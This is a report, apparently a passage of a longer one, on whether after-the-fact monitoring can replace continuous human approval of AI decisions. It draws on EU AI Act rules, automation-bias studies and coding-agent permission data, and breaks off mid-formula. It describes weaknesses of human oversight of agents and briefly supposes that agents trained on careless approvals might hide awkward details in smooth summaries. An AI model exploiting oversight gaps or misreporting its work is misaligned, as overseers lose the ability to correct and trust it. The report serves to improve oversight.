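# Post-deployment human monitoring and feedback as an alternative to continuous human oversight of AI

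## Two ways to keep people responsible for a deployed AI system

Under post-deployment human monitoring, an AI system acts first and people check its work afterwards. They keep records of its decisions, reread a sample of them, collect complaints and reports, and correct the system when they find a fault. Under continuous human oversight, a person approves every output before it takes effect, or watches the system whenever it runs. Both are meant to ensure that when software helps decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job or a prescription, somebody can notice its mistakes and has the power to correct them. People disagree about whether checking afterwards can achieve this where checking everything has become slow, expensive or impossible.

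Suppose a national benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 10,000 applications for income support every working day. The system reads each application, compares it with tax and employment records, and grants or refuses the benefit. If it gets 2% of these decisions wrong, it makes 200 errors a day, paying some people who do not qualify and refusing some who do.

Under per-decision approval, the system only proposes a decision, and a case handler opens the file, reads the proposal and accepts or rejects it. The applicant hears nothing until then. At five minutes a file, the agency needs 833 hours of reading a day, or about 119 people doing only this for seven hours each. At one minute a file, it needs 24 people, but a minute is hardly enough to compare a payslip with a tax record.

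Under live supervision, letters and payments go out as soon as the system decides. A few staff watch the decisions on a screen as they happen and can halt the system at once. Over an eight-hour day, the system makes a decision every 2.9 seconds. That is too fast for staff to read the files, so they watch counts and warnings and step in when something seems odd.

Under post-deployment monitoring, people review the system's decisions afterward instead of watching it make them. The system stores its inputs and decisions. The next morning, two or three reviewers check 200 randomly chosen files from the previous day. An analyst compares refusal rates by region and age group with last month's. Refused applicants can ask for a person to review their case, and the agency records the results of these appeals. When a fault emerges, staff reopen the affected cases and repair or suspend the system. On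 average, the random sample will contain four of the day's 200 wrong decisions. The other 196 stand unless an appeal, a report or a pattern in the figures leads someone to them.

### Four forms of oversight in the 2020 White Paper

The European Commission, the EU's executive, described much the same choice in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of February 2020, which preceded the EU's AI Act. It gave four examples of the form human oversight could take, and noted that the list was not exhaustive:

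- Approval before effect. The output has no effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. The Commission's example was the rejection of an application for social security benefits.
- Effect first, human review afterwards. The output takes effect at once, but a person can still intervene later. Here the example was the rejection of a credit card application.
- Live monitoring with the power to stop. A person follows the system in operation and can deactivate it, as with a stop button in a driverless car.
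- Limits built in at design. Engineers restrict in advance what the system may do, so that a driverless car stops in poor visibility or keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead.

Post-deployment monitoring grew out of the idea that an AI system's decision can take effect before a person reviews it. The White Paper's version of this idea covers only the review of individual decisions, such as a refused credit card application. It does not include sampling decisions, compiling statistics across thousands of cases or repairing the system itself. Built-in limits can be combined with any of the other forms of oversight. For example, the benefits agency could let its system grant applications but never refuse one on its own.

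The Commission used social security refusals as its example of decisions that need approval before they take effect, and credit card refusals as its example of decisions reviewed later. Its only explanation was a general remark that the right type and degree of oversight depends on the system's intended use and its effects on people. Presumably it reasoned that someone without a credit card can apply elsewhere, while someone without income support may have nothing to live on. By that reasoning, the benefits agency should not be relying on post-deployment monitoring alone for its refusals.

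### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much of the literature uses different terms for these arrangements. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote for the European Commission, distinguished three approaches. The lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło explains them in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary on the AI Act. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish without a person's active decision. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself and a person monitors it. With a human in command, a person controls the system at a high level and decides when and how to use it, but does not follow individual cases. In Wojdyło's example of command, a system sets pay rises and the overseer checks that the results as a whole stay within some level of parity, without looking at individual employees' files.

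These labels are hard to tell apart in use, partly because several fields developed them separately. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply data for further training. The third label also varies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) replaces "in command" with "over the loop", meaning a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

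Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to clarify the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision would be made, and on the loop if the decision would go ahead but the person could block or change it. Someone who must approve a decision is therefore in the loop, while someone who has a short time to veto it is on the loop, even though an older scale of automation levels places these two arrangements next to each other.

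The test is clearer than the usual labels, which are applied inconsistently. Wojdyło describes a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches cheating. Wojdyło wants a person to review every removal before it happens and confirm or stop it, and calls this the most rigorous kind of "on the loop" oversight. Baum and Laux would call it "in the loop" if the removal cannot go ahead without confirmation. The meaning of "real time" also varies. Wojdyło uses it to mean that the overseer learns of an output just as it takes effect, too late to prevent it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, uses it for supervision that can still prevent the effect.

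Baum and Laux also sort switches by timing. Synchronous oversight can change a decision before it takes effect, however many hours the review takes. If the benefits agency held every refusal letter overnight until a reviewer had gone through the batch, its review would count as synchronous with a delay. Asynchronous oversight, such as a weekly audit, comes afterwards and changes how the system behaves in future. This definition somewhat understates what the agency can do after the event, since it can also reopen yesterday's refusal and pay the arrears. Anticipatory oversight sets limits beforehand and revises them with experience.

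They argue that a person who clicks "approve" on every file without judging any of them is in the loop but provides no oversight. This is their most awkward conclusion for defenders of approval. In their account, an overseer must be prepared and able to step in, and having a place in the process does not make a person prepared or able.

### Who answers for which system

Two organisations usually share responsibility. Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, calls them the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in its work. In the example, the software company is the provider and the benefits agency is the deployer. They can notice different problems because the agency has the applicants' files and hears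 their complaints, while the company can compare results from every agency that bought the product. The company can also change the software.

A high-risk AI system is one whose errors can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. EU law lists the categories of high-risk system, which include those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits and those that score people's creditworthiness. Adding a human approver does not take a system off the list. The European Commission's guidance page *Essential Services* classifies a system as high-risk even if it only recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. A tool that only works out which office should handle an application is not high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the obligations for listed systems, such as the benefits agency's,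 start on 2 December 2027. One of these obligations, Article 14, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use.

### The case for checking afterwards

Hardly anyone proposes doing without later checks. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* for at least three layers of oversight: correcting single outputs in real time, monitoring and repairing the system's overall behaviour, and enforcing legal and contractual duties. The contested proposal is to drop the real-time layer, at least for some decisions, and rely on the others.

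The most obvious argument is about volume and speed. Mitchell and colleagues observe that AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own, produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and calls approving each of an agent's actions impossible by construction. Even a single action can be too fast for human review. Baum and Laux note that a car that brakes by itself in an emergency leaves nobody time to object, though a person can adjust beforehand how readily it brakes.

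Having to approve every file can also make people less attentive. A handler at the benefits agency reads 84 files a day, and the system gets fewer than two of them wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. If that happens at the agency, 119 people will be approving files without checking them closely. Twenty people checking afterwards could spend half an hour on each of 280 files a day.

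*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on machine learning in everyday operation, supports the cost argument. It finds that continuous manual validation raises both cost and mental workload, and that reviewers differ over what counts as correct. It concludes that the field needs "selective human oversight", but lists several open questions, including when to call in a person, which cases to put first, who should review them and how to settle disagreements. An agency that gives up universal approval has to answer these questions itself.

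Hiring more approvers seems least likely to help with faults that can't be seen in any single file. Gaube and colleagues give two examples, drift, which is a gradual change that makes a system less accurate, and unfairness between groups. Overseers may have to look for these in data from days or weeks. Suppose 1,200 of the agency's daily applicants are over 60, and a change in the system raises their refusal rate from 10% to 13%. A handler who sees about ten of these applicants a day would see an average of 1.3 refusals instead of one, and each refusal may look defensible on its own. An analyst with the whole day's records would see refusals rise from 120 to 156.

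Accountability can also be a reason to prefer monitoring. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A handler who has five minutes to review a persuasive recommendation is close to that position. Under monitoring, the managers who chose the sample size and the threshold for suspending the system have to defend those choices, which seems a fairer way to assign blame.

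### The case against

The central objection remains that errors are corrected only after they have caused harm. The EDPS, the data protection supervisor mentioned above, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight matters most while a system is running, because an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. Suppose a software update makes the benefits system misread one payslip format, which 1% of applicants use, so that it wrongly refuses up to 100 people a day. About two of their files appear in the daily sample, and reviewers may need a week to see that the errors share a cause. By then as many as 500 households have gone without money, and paying them what they were owed does not restore a home that a family has already lost.

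Whether later review is enough therefore depends largely on whether the decision can be reversed. Wojdyło reads the AI Act as allowing after-the-fact review of selected cases where someone can disregard or reverse the output, ideally with periodic tests of decisions that nobody challenged. Where the effect is final, as when the system removes the student from the exam, Wojdyło wants a person to examine every case beforehand. This is one lawyer's interpretation of an unclear text. It also leaves hard cases in between, such as a benefit refusal, which can be formally reversed but sometimes has permanent effects on the applicant's life.

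Mitchell and colleagues, who document the fatigue, argue for improving oversight rather than replacing it with monitoring. They hold that people must assess an agent while it runs, because its mistakes can be serious or irreversible and someone who reads only the final output will not reliably catch them. They propose redesigning the overseer's work with deliberate pauses in the software, staff rotation and training in the signs of fatigue. Anyone who wants to replace approval because it works badly has to explain why improving it would not be enough.

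Later review can also become tedious for the people who do it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors read logged conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and each commented on at least five a week. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback first and used it only once to update the assistant, so for most of the term the comments changed nothing. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, and the stakes were low. But Faas and colleagues expect this kind of review to spread because it scales, and a benefits agency could easily separate the people who find faults from the people who can fix them in the same way.

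Reviewers' lack of authority can also weaken either arrangement. The EDPS cites the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to set school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Much of the disagreement is about the share of errors that approvers catch, which neither side can settle by argument. If the agency's 119 handlers catch 95% of the 200 daily errors, ten get through, and no later review can match that for irreversible harm. If they catch half, 100 wrong decisions a day go out with a person's signature on them, which gives staff a reason not to look again. If they catch one in ten, the agency pays 119 salaries to prevent 20 wrong decisions a day.

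## How well people catch errors when they must watch or approve everything

People who check an automated system's work often miss a large share of its errors, and in several controlled studies they missed most. How many they miss depends on how long they have been checking, how rarely the system is wrong, whether they see its answer before forming their own, how much time they have, and whether they could still do the task without it. A handler at the benefits agency, who reads 84 files a day with fewer than two errors among them, faces most of the conditions that make errors easier to miss.

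### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long anti-submarine patrols tended to miss signals late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their task and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank clock face, one small step a second. Each volunteer watched alone for two hours and had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times each half hour at irregular intervals. Volunteers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter or more in each half hour after that. The jumps were easy to see for anyone paying attention, so poor eyesight cannot explain the decline.

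Most of the loss had occurred by the second half hour, so an agency would need very short shifts to avoid it. The result applies most directly to live supervision, where staff watch a screen and usually do nothing. Per-decision approval at least gives the handler something to do with every file, and its weakness is more likely to be that errors are rare.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they gave up on each picture sooner.

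Handlers can also have sensible reasons to become less likely to object. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. Suppose the agency's handlers would catch 80% of wrong decisions and mistakenly challenge 5% of right ones. In a day they would challenge 160 of the 200 wrong decisions and 490 of the 9,800 right ones. Three in four challenges would be mistaken, and each would take time and perhaps lead to an awkward conversation with a supervisor. Handlers would learn to want stronger evidence before objecting, and would then let more real errors through. A more accurate system makes this worse. If only 0.2% of its decisions were wrong, the same handlers would make about 31 mistaken challenges for every correct one.

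### When the system answers first

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking, appears even when errors are common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this bias with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside the image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

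A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers judge 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings pointed to aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, that were not there. Both experiments grouped their readers by experience:

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Falsely marked brain scans rated unremarkable, read without AI | The same scans, read with AI |
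|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped a great deal. The most experienced readers of brain scans were no more likely to see an aneurysm when the AI had marked one, though each percentage in that comparison came from only 30 readings. Even very experienced mammogram readers got fewer than half the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The mammogram experiment used a simulated AI and compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have done alone. If the agency's handlers caught errors at the rates in that experiment, they would catch between 40 and 91 of the 200 daily errors.

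Real overseers might do worse, because people have more reason to suspect a system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases (30%) than one that is wrong in 2% of them. Reader studies often use an unusual mix of cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases to study the effect of a high cancer rate. In ordinary screening, well under one woman in a hundred has breast cancer.

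Explanations are a common remedy for missed errors, but they can make people's decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. When a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment less often, seemingly because the explanation made the recommendation more persuasive.

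*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse when the AI was better. This is a problem for requiring human approval, since an agency usually automates a decision because the system already does it well. But average accuracy is a poor measure of a safeguard, because a handler who spoils several good decisions may still be worth having if they stop one wrongful eviction.

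### Hiring and lending with a biased system

Overseers can also fail while distrusting the system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. A third of the professionals chose unaided, a third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

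The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the discriminatory AI they discriminated against women and Italians. But they didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them lost money as a result, because the experiment paid them according to how their chosen applicants performed, and the AI usually predicted that better than they did.

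Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The difference hardly matters to the people affected, because the overseers ignored much of the advice and still absorbed some of its bias, probably because discrimination is hard to see in any single pair of applicants. The warning did not prevent this. Summarizing the research, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment used small payments and artificial tasks, so the size of the effect in a real bank is uncertain.

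HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which participants picked three of five candidates for interview, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. How much people defer seems to vary with the task and the people, so an organisation can't assume that its own staff will catch the same share of errors as the people in someone else's study.

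### Time, targets and lost practice

Time pressure makes people more likely to accept a system's answer. The EDPS cites aviation research which found that people tend not to look for evidence against a computer's solution, and that urgency can make this worse. In an office, management often creates the urgency. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but internal targets rewarded the number issued, and many staff processed them without a proper review. Robodebt used simple rules, not AI, but such targets would have the same effect on people approving an AI system's decisions.

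Loss of skill develops more slowly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away operators' daily practice and leaves them with the rare, difficult cases that need the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" when they apply this argument to AI agents.

Some of the best field evidence comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. It also measured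 how well doctors did the task themselves, a skill related to but different from spotting a machine's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by saying that search engine users judge results, while agent users must authorise actions, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do this. At the benefits agency, the more predictable problem is recruitment. After some years of approval work, many handlers will never have decided an application from scratch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, which would take up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

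### Approving what an AI agent does

The most recent evidence on approval comes from coding agents, which write software and, in their more cautious settings, ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had answered 50 or more requests.

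Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where carelessness could not damage their own projects. Still, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the decline over a session fits Mackworth's results.

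In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of how well they catch errors, since most requests are harmless. But the same customers reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Plans may need changing more often, and it is also easier to form an opinion about a plan than about one command in a long series.

Many requests give users too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving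 it allows any code in the script to run.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

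Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could lead people both to hear of more incidents and to approve more carelessly. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of seven types of action. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot establish causation, but it suggests that warning overseers about automation bias, as the EU's AI Act calls for, will achieve little on its own.

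Users often choose to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions and compares newer with more experienced users of its coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and step in when something needs correcting. In this report's terms, they move from per-decision approval to live supervision.

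*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Much of the interrupting is ordinary steering. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason for an interruption was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The figures also leave out harmful actions that nobody interrupted, and people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The data therefore show that experienced users prefer live supervision, but not that they catch more errors with it.

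Careless approval may also cause harm later. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers often use approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and may train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write smooth summaries and hide awkward details. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and give no case of it happening.

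### Green's objection to oversight duties

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), University of Michigan researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies and, drawing on evidence of this kind, argued that they rest on the unproven assumption that people can do the overseeing. If they can't, Green reasoned, requiring oversight does harm in two ways. It makes a flawed system look acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. It also shifts responsibility from the officials who bought the system and the company that built it to the person who approved its output.

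Later studies only partly support the first premise. Most overseers did badly, but very experienced readers of brain scans resisted false findings completely, and users of coding agents rejected two in five plans. A more accurate premise would be that people oversee poorly under the conditions employers usually give them.

The evidence on legitimation consists of individual cases. The EDPS describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. Its makers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many didn't have the time or understand the system well enough to challenge it. That fits Green's account well. Such cases can't show whether the hospitals would have refused the product if nobody had promised them a human check. Some would probably have bought it anyway, leaving patients with even less protection.

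The evidence is mixed on whether operators take the blame when automated systems fail. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system that the operator barely controls. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. In contrast, the royal commission on Robodebt directed its harshest criticism in 2023 at ministers and senior officials. That took a public inquiry, however, which a single wrongly refused applicant will not get.

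Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review both. This seems to us the right burden of proof, but it applies equally to post-deployment monitoring. Reviewers who check decisions the next morning are also open to automation bias, especially if they see the system's answer first, and a monitoring team can make a bad system look respectable as easily as an approver can.

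### What an overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues partly answer Green by breaking effective oversight into conditions that an organisation can check. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an accurate understanding of the situation. Finally, some intervention must be feasible without taking an unacceptable amount of time, effort or money.

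For the benefits agency, information means the payslip and tax record as well as the system's summary of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers record their own view before they see the system's, so that they don't start from its answer. This is slow, and they acknowledge early evidence that users dislike tools that reduce overreliance. Showing people something concrete may be easier. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new files) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

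People who are formally allowed to overrule a system often can't do so in practice. The EDPS describes a system that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An agency that wants its handlers to overturn refusals has to let them do it without a manager's permission and tell them what counts as a good reason. The professionals whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed asked for that kind of guidance, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

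The simplest way to give people more time is to ask them for fewer approvals. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, though its own AI model classified the actions, sometimes without the full context. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether an action can be undone. Users could then focus on the few that can't. This is harder for the benefits agency, because its riskiest decisions are refusals and there may be thousands of them a day.

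Overseers' motivation depends largely on what their employer rewards. Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that favour quick acceptance, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who benefit from an approval should not be the ones to grant it. The professionals interviewed in Gaudeul and colleagues' study saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An individual overseer is therefore unlikely to stop discrimination that the organisation tolerates.

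The framework lists requirements but does not show that meeting them works. Gaube and colleagues applied it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. That is useful to know before a system goes live, but they did not measure how many errors anyone caught.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test whether human oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that staff have been trained and that a stop button exists. This takes few resources, but an agency could pass even if its staff approved everything. Researchers can instead run an experiment in which real overseers work with the system, and count the errors the overseers detect and correctly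 override. Langer and colleagues warn that such experiments need expertise, that their results may not apply to other workplaces, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them. In tests of fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to compare decisions against.

A simple test is enough for ordinary mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues propose "canaries", known errors that an employer plants in a system's output to see whether the overseer notices. The benefits agency could add 100 fictitious applications with wrong decisions to a week's 50,000 real ones. This would raise the error rate only from 2% to about 2.2%, too little to put handlers on alert. If handlers caught half of the planted errors, their estimated catch rate would have a margin of uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way, precise enough to distinguish them from handlers who catch one in ten. The test would not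 measure how well handlers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

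## Recording decisions and detecting changes in the system

People can check a decision afterwards only if somebody kept enough information about it. If the benefits agency stores only the letters it sends, a reviewer can see that it refused an applicant last Tuesday, but cannot find out which payslip the system read or which version of the software read it.

### What to record

A useful log has six entries for each decision:

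| Entry | At the benefits agency | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The application, payslip and tax record, as the system received them | Deciding the case again; comparing this month's applicants with last month's |
| Version | The software version, settings and income rules in force | Tracing a fault to an update |
| Output | Grant or refusal, with any reasons | Comparing refusal rates |
| Confidence | The system's own score for how sure it was | Choosing cases for a closer look |
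| Human action | Who looked at the case, when, and what they changed | Calculating the override rate |
| Later outcome | The result of an appeal or a fraud inquiry | Calculating the error rate |

Storing the output is useful because AI systems often give different outputs for the same input, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. An analyst who ran the same version on the same input again might not get the original output. The later outcome is the hardest entry to get because it comes from another office, sometimes months afterwards, and somebody has to match it to the original decision by case number.

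The AI Act requires less than this table sets out. Article 12, in the marked-up text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For a benefits system, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

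Technical standards should eventually specify the details of logging. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, summarises two drafts, which call for log entries during normal operation, when an automated check reacts and when a person steps in. An entry about an error should include its severity, any retries, any escalation to a person and the steps taken to recover. Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026) that neither standard was final.

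### Retention and privacy

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, gives deployers the same duty. Six months is short for many high-risk decisions. For example, a borrower may default two years after a system approved the loan. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so someone investigating the default could find a full account of how the system was meant to work but no record of what it decided.

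However, datenschutz notizen, a German data protection site, notes that AI logs often contain personal data, such as operators' names or what users typed, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The six-month minimum gives an organisation a clear justification for keeping logs for that long. To keep them longer, the organisation has to make its own case that it needs the data.

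The benefits agency could replace applicants' names with codes and delete the scanned documents after a year, keeping only the coded fields. This would lower the risk but not remove it. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents finding that timestamps and details of activity can help outsiders identify a user even when the log contains no name. Deleting more fields makes the log less useful. For example, without applicants' ages, analysts could not notice that refusals had risen among people over 60.

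According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that those policies cover their particular AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### One organisation has the duty, the other has the data

Both retention duties apply only to logs that an organisation controls, and control depends largely on whose computers run the system. If the software runs on the benefits agency's computers, the company that made it may have no data on its daily operation. Yet the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the company, as provider, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

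Under the same article, deployers "may" provide these data, or the provider may collect them elsewhere. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system and inform the provider "where relevant". They must report risks and serious incidents promptly, but neither article clearly requires the agency to send routine figures on overrides and appeals. The company could therefore be legally required to monitor the system without having a legal right to most of the data it needs.

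Sharing can also be unlawful. Rao and colleagues cite work warning that activity logs may contain personal data which an organisation cannot share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. The purchase contract could instead require the agency to provide weekly counts of, for example, decisions, overrides and successful appeals for each software version. These counts contain no names and are enough to detect many problems. Finding the cause of a problem usually requires some of the actual files, so the contract should also specify how the company's engineers can examine them, perhaps on the agency's premises.

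### Three kinds of change

Drift can make a system less accurate even if nobody touches the software. It has three main forms.

The inputs can change, for example when employers adopt a new payslip format or more self-employed people apply. The right answer for any given file stays the same, but the system receives more files of a kind it handles badly.

The mix of cases, meaning the share of applicants who qualify, can change. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 3% of people who qualify and wrongly pays 0.5% of those who don't. If 60% of applicants qualify, it gets 2% of all decisions wrong. If a recession raises that share to 80%, it gets 2.5% wrong, even though it treats each kind of applicant as before.

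The right answer for the same input can also change. If parliament lowers the income limit, an applicant who qualified in December may no longer qualify in January with the same payslip. A system that still applies the old limit will make mistakes on files that look ordinary.

### Measuring input drift

A common measure of change in the inputs is the population stability index, which banks have long used to check credit scores. An analyst sorts cases into groups and compares each group's current share of all cases, aᵢ, with its share in a baseline period, bᵢ:

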